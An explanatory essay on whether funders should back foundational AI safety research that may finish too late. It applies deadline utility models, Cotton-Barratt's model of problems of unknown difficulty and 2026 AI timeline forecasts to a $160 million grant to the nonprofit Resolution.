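# Whether to fund research on a hard problem that may not be solved before a deadline

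## The question and the factors that decide it

Some research is useful only if it finishes before a particular event, and nobody can promise that it will. Suppose a funder can give $10 million a year for five years to foundational AI safety research, meaning work on the basic theory of how to make very capable AI systems do what people intend. The researchers may find nothing, or they may find the answer two years after companies have built the systems that needed it. The same $50 million could instead pay for tests and safeguards on this year's and next year's AI systems.

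A choice of this kind came up in the summer of 2026, at about three times the size. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus had started in June. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. None of the money depends on proving a theorem. Resolution's founders describe their plan as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and they expect that the work may come too late, because they think superintelligence, AI far beyond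 human level at any intellectual work, could arrive within a few years.

### Deadlines, hard and gradual

A deadline is the moment after which an answer loses most or all of its value. Engineers of real-time computer systems use the sharpest version: in *Time/Utility Functions*, an action with a hard deadline has a utility of 1 if it finishes by then and 0 if it does not. Breese and Horvitz (2013), in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks*, gave the same step shape to the value of a computed result. If the result arrives at time *t* and the deadline is *a*, then

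V(t) = k if t ≤ a, and V(t) = 0 if t > a.

The expected value is then *k* multiplied by the probability of finishing in time. A result is worth the same whether it arrives a day or a decade before the deadline.

Breese and Horvitz wrote about a program that first spends time restating a problem in an easier form and then solves the restated problem. A longer first stage can shorten the second, but both use the same limited time. Foundational research involves a similar tradeoff over years, since time spent getting the concepts right may reduce the engineering needed later, but no engineering gets done in the meantime. The analogy doesn't extend to data, because Breese and Horvitz could run their methods on large numbers of randomly generated problems and record how long each stage took, while nobody has a similar record for theories of AI safety.

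A late answer often still has some value. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) modelled emergency treatments whose value falls with delay, either linearly or exponentially. They measured the loss in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second. In one simulated case, their program, Protos, computed for 20 seconds before recommending against a dangerous ventilation therapy for a patient with breathing trouble. When they reduced the loss from delay and changed nothing else, Protos computed for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation. How long a research programme is worth continuing likewise depends on how steeply the value of its answer falls with delay.

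The date of the deadline may also be unknown. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) represents an uncertain deadline as a probability distribution over dates. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes deadlines that give a warning signal just before they fall from those that don't, a difference that matters a good deal for AI. An agent that gets no warning doesn't know when the sharp drop in utility will come.

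A funder who doesn't know when the deadline will fall has to average over the possible dates. For example, if a programme has a 2% chance of finishing within 5 years, 10% within 10 and 40% within 20, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at each of those three points, the chance of finishing in time is the average of the three figures, a little over 17%. Planning on the middle date alone would underestimate the chance at 10%, because it ignores the possibility that the researchers get 20 years.

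### Why transformative AI acts as a deadline

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to have the behaviour, goals and values that people intend. This is roughly the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which says that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* adds that the systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, treats the belief that aligning AI with human values would avert catastrophe as contested, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whose values those would be.

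After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to behave as intended, relying in part on people's judgements of its outputs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that people may be unable to judge reliably what a far more capable system is doing. Methods that work today could therefore stop working at about the time when failure would do the most harm.

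In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean systems capable enough to change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because it is the one that matters for planning, since most plans should produce their results before AI reaches it, and events are likely to disrupt plans that take longer.

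How strict the deadline is depends on what one expects to happen at the threshold. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the starkest view. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly the current level of understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. If they are right, the step function fits almost exactly, because an alignment method would be worth nothing after extinction. On a milder view, the first powerful systems do damage or entrench bad habits, but a late result still improves the systems that follow. Its value then declines gradually with delay, as in the medical cases.

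On either view, the threshold is blurred, and the working deadline for a method may come before it. Ord compares the threshold to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud plainly from below, but they could not say exactly when they walked into it. The deadline may come earlier because Resolution calls for grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, so developers would need the method while they were still deciding how to build the system.

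### Foundational research and near-term safety work

Foundational research is work on the basic concepts and theory of a problem, with no usable product expected soon. Ord lists it with founding a field and completing a doctorate as things that can bring large benefits, but only after several years. In AI safety, the term covers quite different activities.

One example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and how an ideal reasoner would decide. Another is explaining fully how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Resolution's founders argue that a very complete theory of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial, since one could rule out certain outcomes by examining the training data and process. They do not expect to develop such a complete theory, but aim to understand deep learning better.

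Other researchers look for formal guarantees. One kind, an asymptotic guarantee, is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution does not intend to produce one for neural networks; it hopes to prove guarantees under assumptions about training and then push real practice towards meeting those assumptions. The founding statement of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, argues for proofs on the grounds that testing finds failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. ARIA's *Funded projects* presents the teams of a British government programme that also funds this kind of work, through research in category theory, an abstract branch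 of mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification.

Near-term safety work is meant for present AI systems or those of the next year or two. Most of the urgent items that Casper and Mindermann list are of this kind: harder tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, and monitoring of AI agents while they run. A funder can usually tell within a grant period whether such a project has worked.

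The two kinds of work often compete for the same budget. Open Philanthropy (2025), now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 research areas, from activation monitoring (watching a model's internal signals for signs of trouble) to the theory of why training settles on one solution out of the many that fit the data. A single project can also include both kinds. One of the 60 projects that UK AISI announced, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The mathematics is basic physics and statistics, but the plan includes tests on modern architectures at meaningful scale.

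### The product

The worth of the grant, compared with the best other use of the money, is

value = s × m × u × B + R − A

where

- *s* is the chance that the added effort produces the insight;
- *m* is the chance, given an insight, that somebody turns it into a usable method before the deadline (the time this takes is the conversion time);
- *u* is the chance of uptake, given a method in time: decision-makers learn of it, understand it and act on it;
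- *B* is how much better things go if they do;
- *R* is the expected worth of what the work leaves behind when it fails, such as partial results, trained people or proof that an approach is closed;
- *A* is what the money would have achieved elsewhere.

As an example with invented figures, if *s* is 10%, *m* is 30% and *u* is 40%, their product is 1.2%. If success would be worth $10 billion to the world, the first term is $120 million. Adding $10 million for *R* and subtracting $80 million for *A* puts the grant $50 million ahead. Halving any one of the three probabilities reduces the first term to $60 million and puts the grant $10 million behind. How promising the mathematics is affects only *s*, so the funder could be right about the mathematics and the grant could still fall behind because uptake is too unlikely.

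Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from plan to influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, a mild discount. The discount for a foundational programme could be far heavier on the same view of AI because, unlike a book, it has no roughly predictable schedule.

The formula should measure counterfactual value, the difference between what happens with the funding and what would have happened without it. *A* accounts for the money's other uses. *B* must also exclude whatever other researchers would have achieved anyway. Suppose that a rival group would reach the same result one year later. Without a deadline, the grant lets people use the result a year earlier. A hard deadline adds a much less likely but much larger benefit, because the grant secures the whole value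 of the answer if the deadline falls between the two dates.

### Where the factors depend on one another

The probabilities can be multiplied only because each one assumes that the earlier step has succeeded. But a single number for *m* doesn't account for when the insight arrives, and an insight in year two leaves far more time for conversion than the same insight in year nine. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) includes this effect in its model of work under a deadline, where the return to progress shrinks as the deadline approaches.

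Some factors also move together because they share a cause. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the chance of finding a method in time is 5% and the chance of uptake is 20%; if it is slow, they are 35% and 60%. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives a 20% × 40%, or 8%, chance of both. Multiplying within each scenario gives 1% and 21%, which average to 11%. Averaging first understates the chance of success here, but it can overstate the grant's effect in other cases, for example if slow progress gives rival researchers time to find the answer and so reduces the grant's own contribution.

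*Which questions can't we punt*, an essay about research on AI strategy, predicts that AI will multiply the capacity for such research, which could make much of today's work nearly worthless unless it helps before then. One commenter suggested a simple discount. If there is a 50% chance that AI does more than a hundred times as much work on a topic, the value of working on it now roughly halves. One author accepted the arithmetic but doubted the framing, because work done now matters mainly in scenarios where the AI help doesn't come. The author proposed imagining those scenarios and estimating a researcher's leverage in them, meaning how much good a unit of effort does in a scenario, regardless of how likely the scenario is. The commenter agreed that this is technically correct but found it harder to use when setting priorities. Estimating leverage is probably worth the effort for a large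 grant, because the simple discount assumes that effort does equal good in every scenario where the AI help is missing.

The most awkward dependence is between *s* and *B*, because both depend on how hard the problem is. If it is easy, the programme will probably solve it, but so will somebody else. If it is very hard, neither the programme nor anyone else will solve it in time. The grant makes a difference between these extremes, where existing effort would miss the deadline and the extra effort would not. The width of that range depends on how difficult the problem might be, and well-informed people disagree about this almost completely. At a debate in August 2026, written up by gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he expects the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, raised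 his hand to show he strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, *s* is close to zero for any grant of realistic size, and a funder is paying for *R*. Resolution has allowed for that possibility. It also aims to exhibit obstacles that show alignment to be difficult, and it gives the freedom to be loud about them as a reason for staying outside the AI companies.

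## The chance of solving a problem whose difficulty is unknown

The chance *s* that added effort produces the insight is hard to estimate when nobody knows how much effort the problem needs. Giving every child a laptop is a hard project, but a planner can estimate its cost fairly well because most of the work repeats known steps. Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasted it with building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values, where even the order of magnitude of the cost is unclear. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he proposed a way to estimate the chance of success despite this uncertainty.

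### From a threshold to a box

In the model, every problem has a difficulty *D*, the fixed total effort needed to solve it. Researchers have nothing until they have put in *D*, and then they have the complete solution. A graph of success against effort is therefore a single step at *D*. Nobody knows *D* beforehand, and averaging over its possible values gives a chance of success that rises gradually with effort.

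Cotton-Barratt offers a test for whether someone is ignorant enough for the model to apply. They pass if there is no amount *X* for which they are more than 30% confident that *D* lies between *X* and 10*X*. Three tenfold ranges can then hold at most 90% of the probability, so their beliefs must span more than three orders of magnitude. The 30% threshold is adjustable.

On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, such beliefs would usually form a wide, smooth hump. The box model replaces the hump with a rectangle. Between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest plausible difficulty *y*, each doubling of total effort is equally likely to solve the problem. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then

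ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

In the case that Cotton-Barratt draws, the box is never off by much more than a factor of two over the central range. An error of that size is tolerable when we can't say whether an answer will cost a hundred million dollars or ten billion, though it would be bad in a building estimate.

If researchers have spent *z* without solving the problem, and would have recognised an answer, *D* must be larger than *z*, so we remove the probability below *z* and scale up the rest. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). Adding up these chances as effort grows from *z* to *Z* gives a total chance of success of ln(Z/z)/ln(y/z).

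This still takes for granted that *y* will be enough. In a follow-up essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt uses *p* for the chance that researchers will have solved the problem by the time total effort reaches *y*. The remaining 1 − *p* covers problems that are harder than that or impossible. The chance that the added effort succeeds is therefore

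s = p × ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z).

The fraction is the share of the doublings between past effort and *y* that the new money pays for.

### Adding $50 million to $50 million

Suppose that funders have already spent $50 million on a line of foundational research without success, and that a new grant would add $10 million a year for five years. Suppose also that there is an even chance of an answer by the time total spending reaches 1,000 times the past amount, which is $50 billion. If nobody else contributes, the grant's chance of success is

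0.5 × ln(2) / ln(1,000) = 0.5 × 0.693 / 6.908 ≈ 5%.

A thousandfold increase contains about ten doublings. They share the 50% equally, and the grant pays for one of them.

Each year of the grant raises the chance of solving the problem by less than the year before. The first $10 million adds 1.3 percentage points and the fifth adds 0.8. Another $10 million after the grant ends would add about 0.7, because it would increase total effort by only 10%, compared with 20% for the first $10 million.

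In the earlier example with invented figures, the grant came out $50 million ahead of the alternative with a 10% chance of an insight, but it would be $10 million behind with a 5% chance. Changing the inputs to the formula can therefore change the decision, and some inputs matter more than others. The table gives the chance of success from doubling past effort under different assumptions.

| Chance *p* of an answer by *y* | *y* is 100 times past effort | *y* is 1,000 times past effort | *y* is 1,000,000 times past effort |
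|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Raising the top of the range from a thousand times past effort to a million times only halves the result, because the result depends on the logarithm of *y*. Cotton-Barratt considers this fortunate, since the amount of work still needed is the input that requires the most guesswork. An error in *p* is not reduced in this way. Someone who thinks the problem is probably impossible, or beyond any effort humans could make, will get a number several times lower than someone who thinks there is an even chance that it can be solved.

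Cotton-Barratt had begun with a different curve, for a person who knows nothing about the scale of a problem. That person's curve should have the same shape in thousands of dollars as in billions, which leads to a power law. After effort *z* without success, the result is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is α/z, and a smaller α means a thicker tail. He took the idea from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which used a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers have a clear path to AI of general human ability. One of their justifications was Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds from the record of past trials.

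For a grant of this size, the two curves give similar chances of success. A Pareto distribution that also gives a 50% chance by 1,000 times past effort has an α of about 0.1, and it gives the $50 million grant a 6.7% chance instead of 5%. The curves differ more at the extremes, where a Pareto distribution implies that enough effort is certain to solve any problem, which is false of impossible ones. The box requires a guess at *y*, but Cotton-Barratt thinks that people can judge the width of a box more easily than the value of α, and he is probably right, because few people have any intuition about a shape parameter.

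### What a deadline changes

Solvable research problems usually get solved eventually, so without a deadline, extra money mainly brings the answer forward. Cotton-Barratt calculates that if other funders are spending *R* a year on the same problem, an extra dollar brings the answer forward by 1/*R* of a year. If having the answer for a year is worth *B*, the extra dollar gains *B*/*R*, provided that the problem is eventually solved.

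An answer might come only after other funders have increased their spending, and by then one dollar saves less time. Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a steady rate, which under the box model makes the chance of an answer the same every year until total spending reaches *y*. Adding up the gain over all those years, weighted by the chance of an answer in each, gives approximately

value per dollar = p × B / (R × ln(y/z)),

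where *R* is now current annual spending. He tried it on nuclear fusion, with spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it already has. The result is about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He took this as a sign that the world may be spending far too little on fusion, and as a reason to repeat the calculation with better-researched numbers.

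The fusion estimate depends on the answer being useful whenever it arrives. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) applies the box to problems that must be solved by a deadline, such as open questions in AI alignment. The grant then makes a difference only if *D* lies between the total effort everyone else would reach by the deadline and that total plus the effort the grant pays for.

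The effect of a grant therefore depends heavily on how much other people spend. Suppose other funders put $10 million a year into the same line of research and the deadline is ten years away. Total effort by then reaches $150 million without the grant and $200 million with it. The grant adds 2.1 points to the chance of an answer in time, less than half of the 5% chance it would have alone. If the others spend $100 million a year, the chance that somebody succeeds in time rises to about 22%, but the grant contributes only 0.3 points of that.

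Relying on a single best guess of the difficulty can misstate a grant's chance of solving the problem. If the guess is $90 million, a grant that raises total effort from $50 million to $100 million seems certain to succeed, but the chance calculated in the box is 5%. finm worries that people working on AI problems of unknown difficulty overestimate their chance of making the difference in this way, and recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one's own effort will probably not decide the outcome while recognising that a small chance can still justify it. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make the chance seem too low. If the guess is $200 million, the same grant looks hopeless, although the problem may be easier than that.

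He also pointed out that an uncertain deadline makes the problem somewhat more like the fusion case. If nobody knows when the deadline will fall, an answer that comes a year earlier has some chance of arriving just in time, so even a small speedup has some expected value.

### Where the box fits badly

The model treats research as all or nothing, which it seldom is. finm lists this as a simplification, since a partial solution may be worth something, and so may work that continues after people consider the problem solved. This is the least troubling of the assumptions for a funder, who can include the value of partial results in *R*, the term in the earlier formula for what failed work leaves behind, and keep the strict meaning of *s*.

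A large fixed cost is a bigger problem for the formula above. The Global Priorities Project essay describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably requires 1,000 units. No total below 1,000 can succeed, and the plausible totals may cluster just above it. A commenter on a later essay gave the example of finding and distributing a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on this at the start of the pandemic, but going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced an appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay for reaching billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Similarly, if an alignment method would need $200 million of experiments however good the idea behind it, the first $150 million has no chance of delivering the method, so the formula overstates the chance that a small programme will succeed.

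Researchers may also know that they are not close to a solution. Nobody who follows fusion thinks that another $100 today will solve it today, yet the box assigns some chance to every dollar. Cotton-Barratt multiplies the result by a correction factor, θ, which is close to zero for a problem such as sending people to other stars. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses a related method to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, based on the effort that had failed to produce it by the end of 2020. An analyst can add the assumption that success will not come within six years but could come at any time after that.

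Cotton-Barratt argues that a low chance of success in the near term matters less than it seems to, because money spent today still brings forward an answer that comes much later. A deadline weakens this argument. Suppose everyone agrees that no answer will come before total spending reaches $200 million, and that there is a 50% chance of one by the time it reaches $50 billion. If other funders would bring the total to $400 million before the deadline, the $50 million grant adds about 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success. If they would bring it only to $100 million, the grant adds nothing, because the total would still be below $200 million. A funder who believes a foundational problem is far from being solved therefore has to consider whether others will spend enough before the deadline.

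Some problems have no solution. When a reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long one should expect to practise before a spell from *Harry Potter* works, he agreed that he should have said he was assuming the task is possible. His remedy is to discount by the chance that the problem is solvable. If that chance is one in four, working on the problem is worth a quarter of what it would be if it were known to be solvable. The estimate of *p* can include this chance, and should fall as failures accumulate. In the running example, half of the box is used up when total effort reaches about $1.6 billion. If the problem is still unsolved by then, the chance that $50 billion will be enough falls from a half to a third.

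The model also counts all effort in one unit, which recent results in mathematics have made hard to defend. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to one of its AI systems and published results on 372 of them. The system solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%, at a computing cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The salaries already spent on a problem may therefore be a poor measure of how much effort an AI system would need. The results do support the assumption that difficulties spread widely, because if the problems had all been about equally hard, the same modest effort would have solved nearly all of them or nearly none. They can't show whether the spread is flat, because they cover only one level of effort.

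### Returns across a whole field

So far the logarithm has described our ignorance of how hard a single problem is. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2014), Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual output of a research field follows roughly the same curve, so each doubling of total resources produces about the same amount of progress.

The reason is easiest to see in a field with equally many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty. Ten problems that cost $1 million each take $10 million to solve, and ten that cost $10 million each take $100 million. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, the second batch costs ten times as much for the same benefit. In *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt finds that the pattern roughly holds even when researchers choose their problems badly. In one simulation, they worked on 100 problems in parallel, knowing nothing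 about which were easy. As total effort grew from 200 units to 1,000, the return on further effort fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with the fifth predicted by the logarithmic rule.

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. Annual approvals of new drugs in the United States have also failed to keep up with exponentially growing spending, though Cotton-Barratt notes that the exhaustion of easy targets may not fully explain this. He also points to manufacturing, where each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, and to quality of life, which rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

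One can use a measured rate of progress to estimate the benefit of more research. If medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in total research effort adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole gain to research.

The rule fits young fields less well. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under a square-root rule, quadrupling the effort doubles the output, so returns decline more slowly than under a logarithmic one. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that the number of first-rate contributors is a fair measure of progress, but if it is, the slower decline would favour foundational AI safety, a young field.

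This evidence doesn't help much in estimating whether a single decisive problem will be solved. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next best, because progress there comes in a jump. He recommends the single-problem model for those fields. A field whose main purpose is to align superintelligence before a deadline looks like one of them. The record of drug approvals and scientific discoveries can make steady partial progress more plausible, but it can't be used to check the 5% figure independently.

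### How much tractability varies

Charitable funders often compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how readily they yield to effort. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 and Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The box model leads to the same three factors. If *k* stands for p/ln(y/z), one more dollar adds *k*/*z* to the chance of success and is worth *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the problem's scale, 1/*z* is its neglectedness and *k* is its tractability. In the running example, *k* is about 0.07.

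In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Kwa (2022) argues that *k* varies much less between problems than people assume. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%. He thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, including founding a colony on Mars and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy are rarely still open. Most candidates should therefore lie within a hundredfold range, from 1% to 100% per doubling. The running example, at 5%, is in the lower half of that range.

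Kwa also cites evidence that mathematicians used to prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. That pattern has since broken. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems and people working closely with them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. Kwa was right to count the hypothesis as solvable, but because the proof was made with AI, it doesn't show what a thousand times as many human mathematicians would have achieved.

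Critics in the discussion of Kwa's essay asked whether he had assumed his conclusion. Someone conceded in reply that the hundredfold range follows from assuming that tractability changes little as a problem becomes less neglected. Commenters also discussed a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. One thought the student probably still had a better than 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, since they might find a trick. Another thought the chance could well be lower, because the student would already have tried every method they knew. They came closer to agreement when they asked whether the student could learn new material in the meantime. For a research programme, this suggests considering whether new money would bring in new methods or pay for more attempts with the old ones.

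Kwa allows an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack". A commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described the core of the alignment problem in nearly the same terms. A funder who agrees with the institute should place alignment outside the hundredfold range, which makes 5% far too high for an ordinary foundational grant. There is no reason for this correction if the funder thinks the current research plans are real attacks.

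In the most neglected fields, it can also be hard to turn money into research. One commenter proposed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for philanthropists but gave up after finding no organisation that worked on it and could take the money. A small *z* in the formula raises the estimated effect of each dollar, but only a dollar that turns into research has that effect. For a similar reason, part of the grant to Resolution depends on how hiring goes. If a funder doubles the budget but the number of capable researchers grows by only a fifth, the effort in the running example rises from $50 million to the equivalent of $60 million, and the chance of success is 1.3% instead of the 5% it would be if effort had doubled.

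## The chance that the deadline comes first

A research project that finishes in 2031 delivers its full value only if transformative AI has not arrived by then. Suppose a project would be worth *V* if there were no deadline, and *S(T)* is the chance that the deadline has not passed by the project's finishing date, *T*. With a hard deadline, the project is worth

V × S(T).

In the formula for the worth of a grant, this weight is part of *m*, the chance of a usable method in time.

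For Ord's book, the weight is 80%. After publishing *The Precipice*, his earlier book on existential risk, he thought too little time remained to write another, but he now thinks he overrated that argument.

### What a longer project has to offer

Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, so on his view a ten-year project keeps between 50% and 80% of its value. To beat an alternative that pays off immediately, the project has to be between 1.25 and 2 times as valuable before that discount. Many projects could be, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Anyone who expects AI sooner than Ord does should guess lower than half.

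Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is one of those people. In March 2026, Ord took Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and split it by US presidential term. The first two columns of the table are Ord's, and the others are calculated from them.

| Project ends with | Chance that AI arrives during the term | Value the project keeps | Value needed to match a project ending in January 2029 |
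|---|---|---|---|
| the present term (January 2029) | 28% | 72% | 1 |
| the next term (January 2033) | 35% | 37% | 1.9 times |
| the term after that (January 2037) | 13% | 24% | 3 times |

A project that needs four more years therefore has to be about twice as valuable as one that ends with the present term. This is hard to meet when the two are versions of the same project, but easy when the shorter one only patches a problem that the longer one might solve.

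The comparison between the first two rows depends only on what might happen between January 2029 and January 2033. If Kokotajlo raised his probability for the present term from 28% to 50% and left his later odds unchanged, the shorter project would keep 50% of its value and the longer one 26%, so the longer one would still need to be about twice as valuable. Both would become less valuable relative to work that pays off next summer. If the present term ends without transformative AI, the share of its value that the longer project keeps rises from 37% to 51%, so a funder who can stop or extend a grant partway through should recalculate then.

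A foundational programme has no fixed finishing date, so each possible date needs its own weight. Suppose a programme has a 4% chance of succeeding at the end of each of the three terms, or 12% in total. On Kokotajlo's March figures, its chance of succeeding before the deadline is 5.3%, and more than half of that comes from the chance that it finishes by January 2029.

A softer deadline favours the longer project. If a late answer keeps a fifth of its value, the first two weights become 78% and 50%, and the longer project needs to be only about 1.6 times as valuable. But a project can lose value before the deadline. Ord points out that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote, and that by 2035 different companies or countries may lead the field. A method that depends on the details of present systems could be obsolete by then,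 even if the deadline has not passed. Theory that does not depend on those details is less exposed to this risk.

### How forecasts moved during 2026

Forecasts shifted only a little between spring and late summer. In April, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter.

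The large change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had given the speed-up implied by these figures less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they reported that all of them now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

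The speed-up matters so much because researchers' labour is only one input to AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that testing new algorithms also takes computing power, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. She therefore estimates that doubling the overall pace may require AI to make researchers about ten times faster. This estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of twelvefold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

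Other forecasters also moved towards earlier dates, though they still disagree widely. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In March, Ord had reported Patel's median as 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human. By late November, Patel was defending his expectation of superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains much more doubtful that AI can speed up its own development for long without more computing power. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) gives Erdil's and Kokotajlo's latest figures.

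In late July, forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A copy of the forecast that Longterm Wiki saved in February shows an estimate of April 2033. They had therefore moved their estimate more than two years closer before METR published anything about Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Early 2026 | Latest |
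|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI better than top human experts | 28% by January 2029 | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | full automation (of remote work, in the earlier forecast) | median 2045 | median 2040 |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | April 2033 | November 2030 (July) |

Most of the November revisions respond to the same METR study, so a funder who counted each shortened forecast as a new piece of evidence would shorten their own forecast too much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the most important part of the case for shorter forecasts.

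Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a separate reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now. Since Ord defines transformative AI by its effects on civilisation, fast progress on benchmarks doesn't settle when transformative AI will arrive.

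Ord argued in March that the lasting disagreement among well-informed people justifies a broad distribution over dates, and the autumn forecasts still fit that argument. Suppose a funder gives Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts equal weight and treats their milestones as the same deadline. A project that ends in December 2028 then keeps at most 65% of its value. One that ends in 2040 keeps at least 25%, because it keeps half under Erdil's forecast even if it keeps nothing under Kokotajlo's. Long projects therefore keep a fair part of their value if the funder gives the slower forecast substantial weight.

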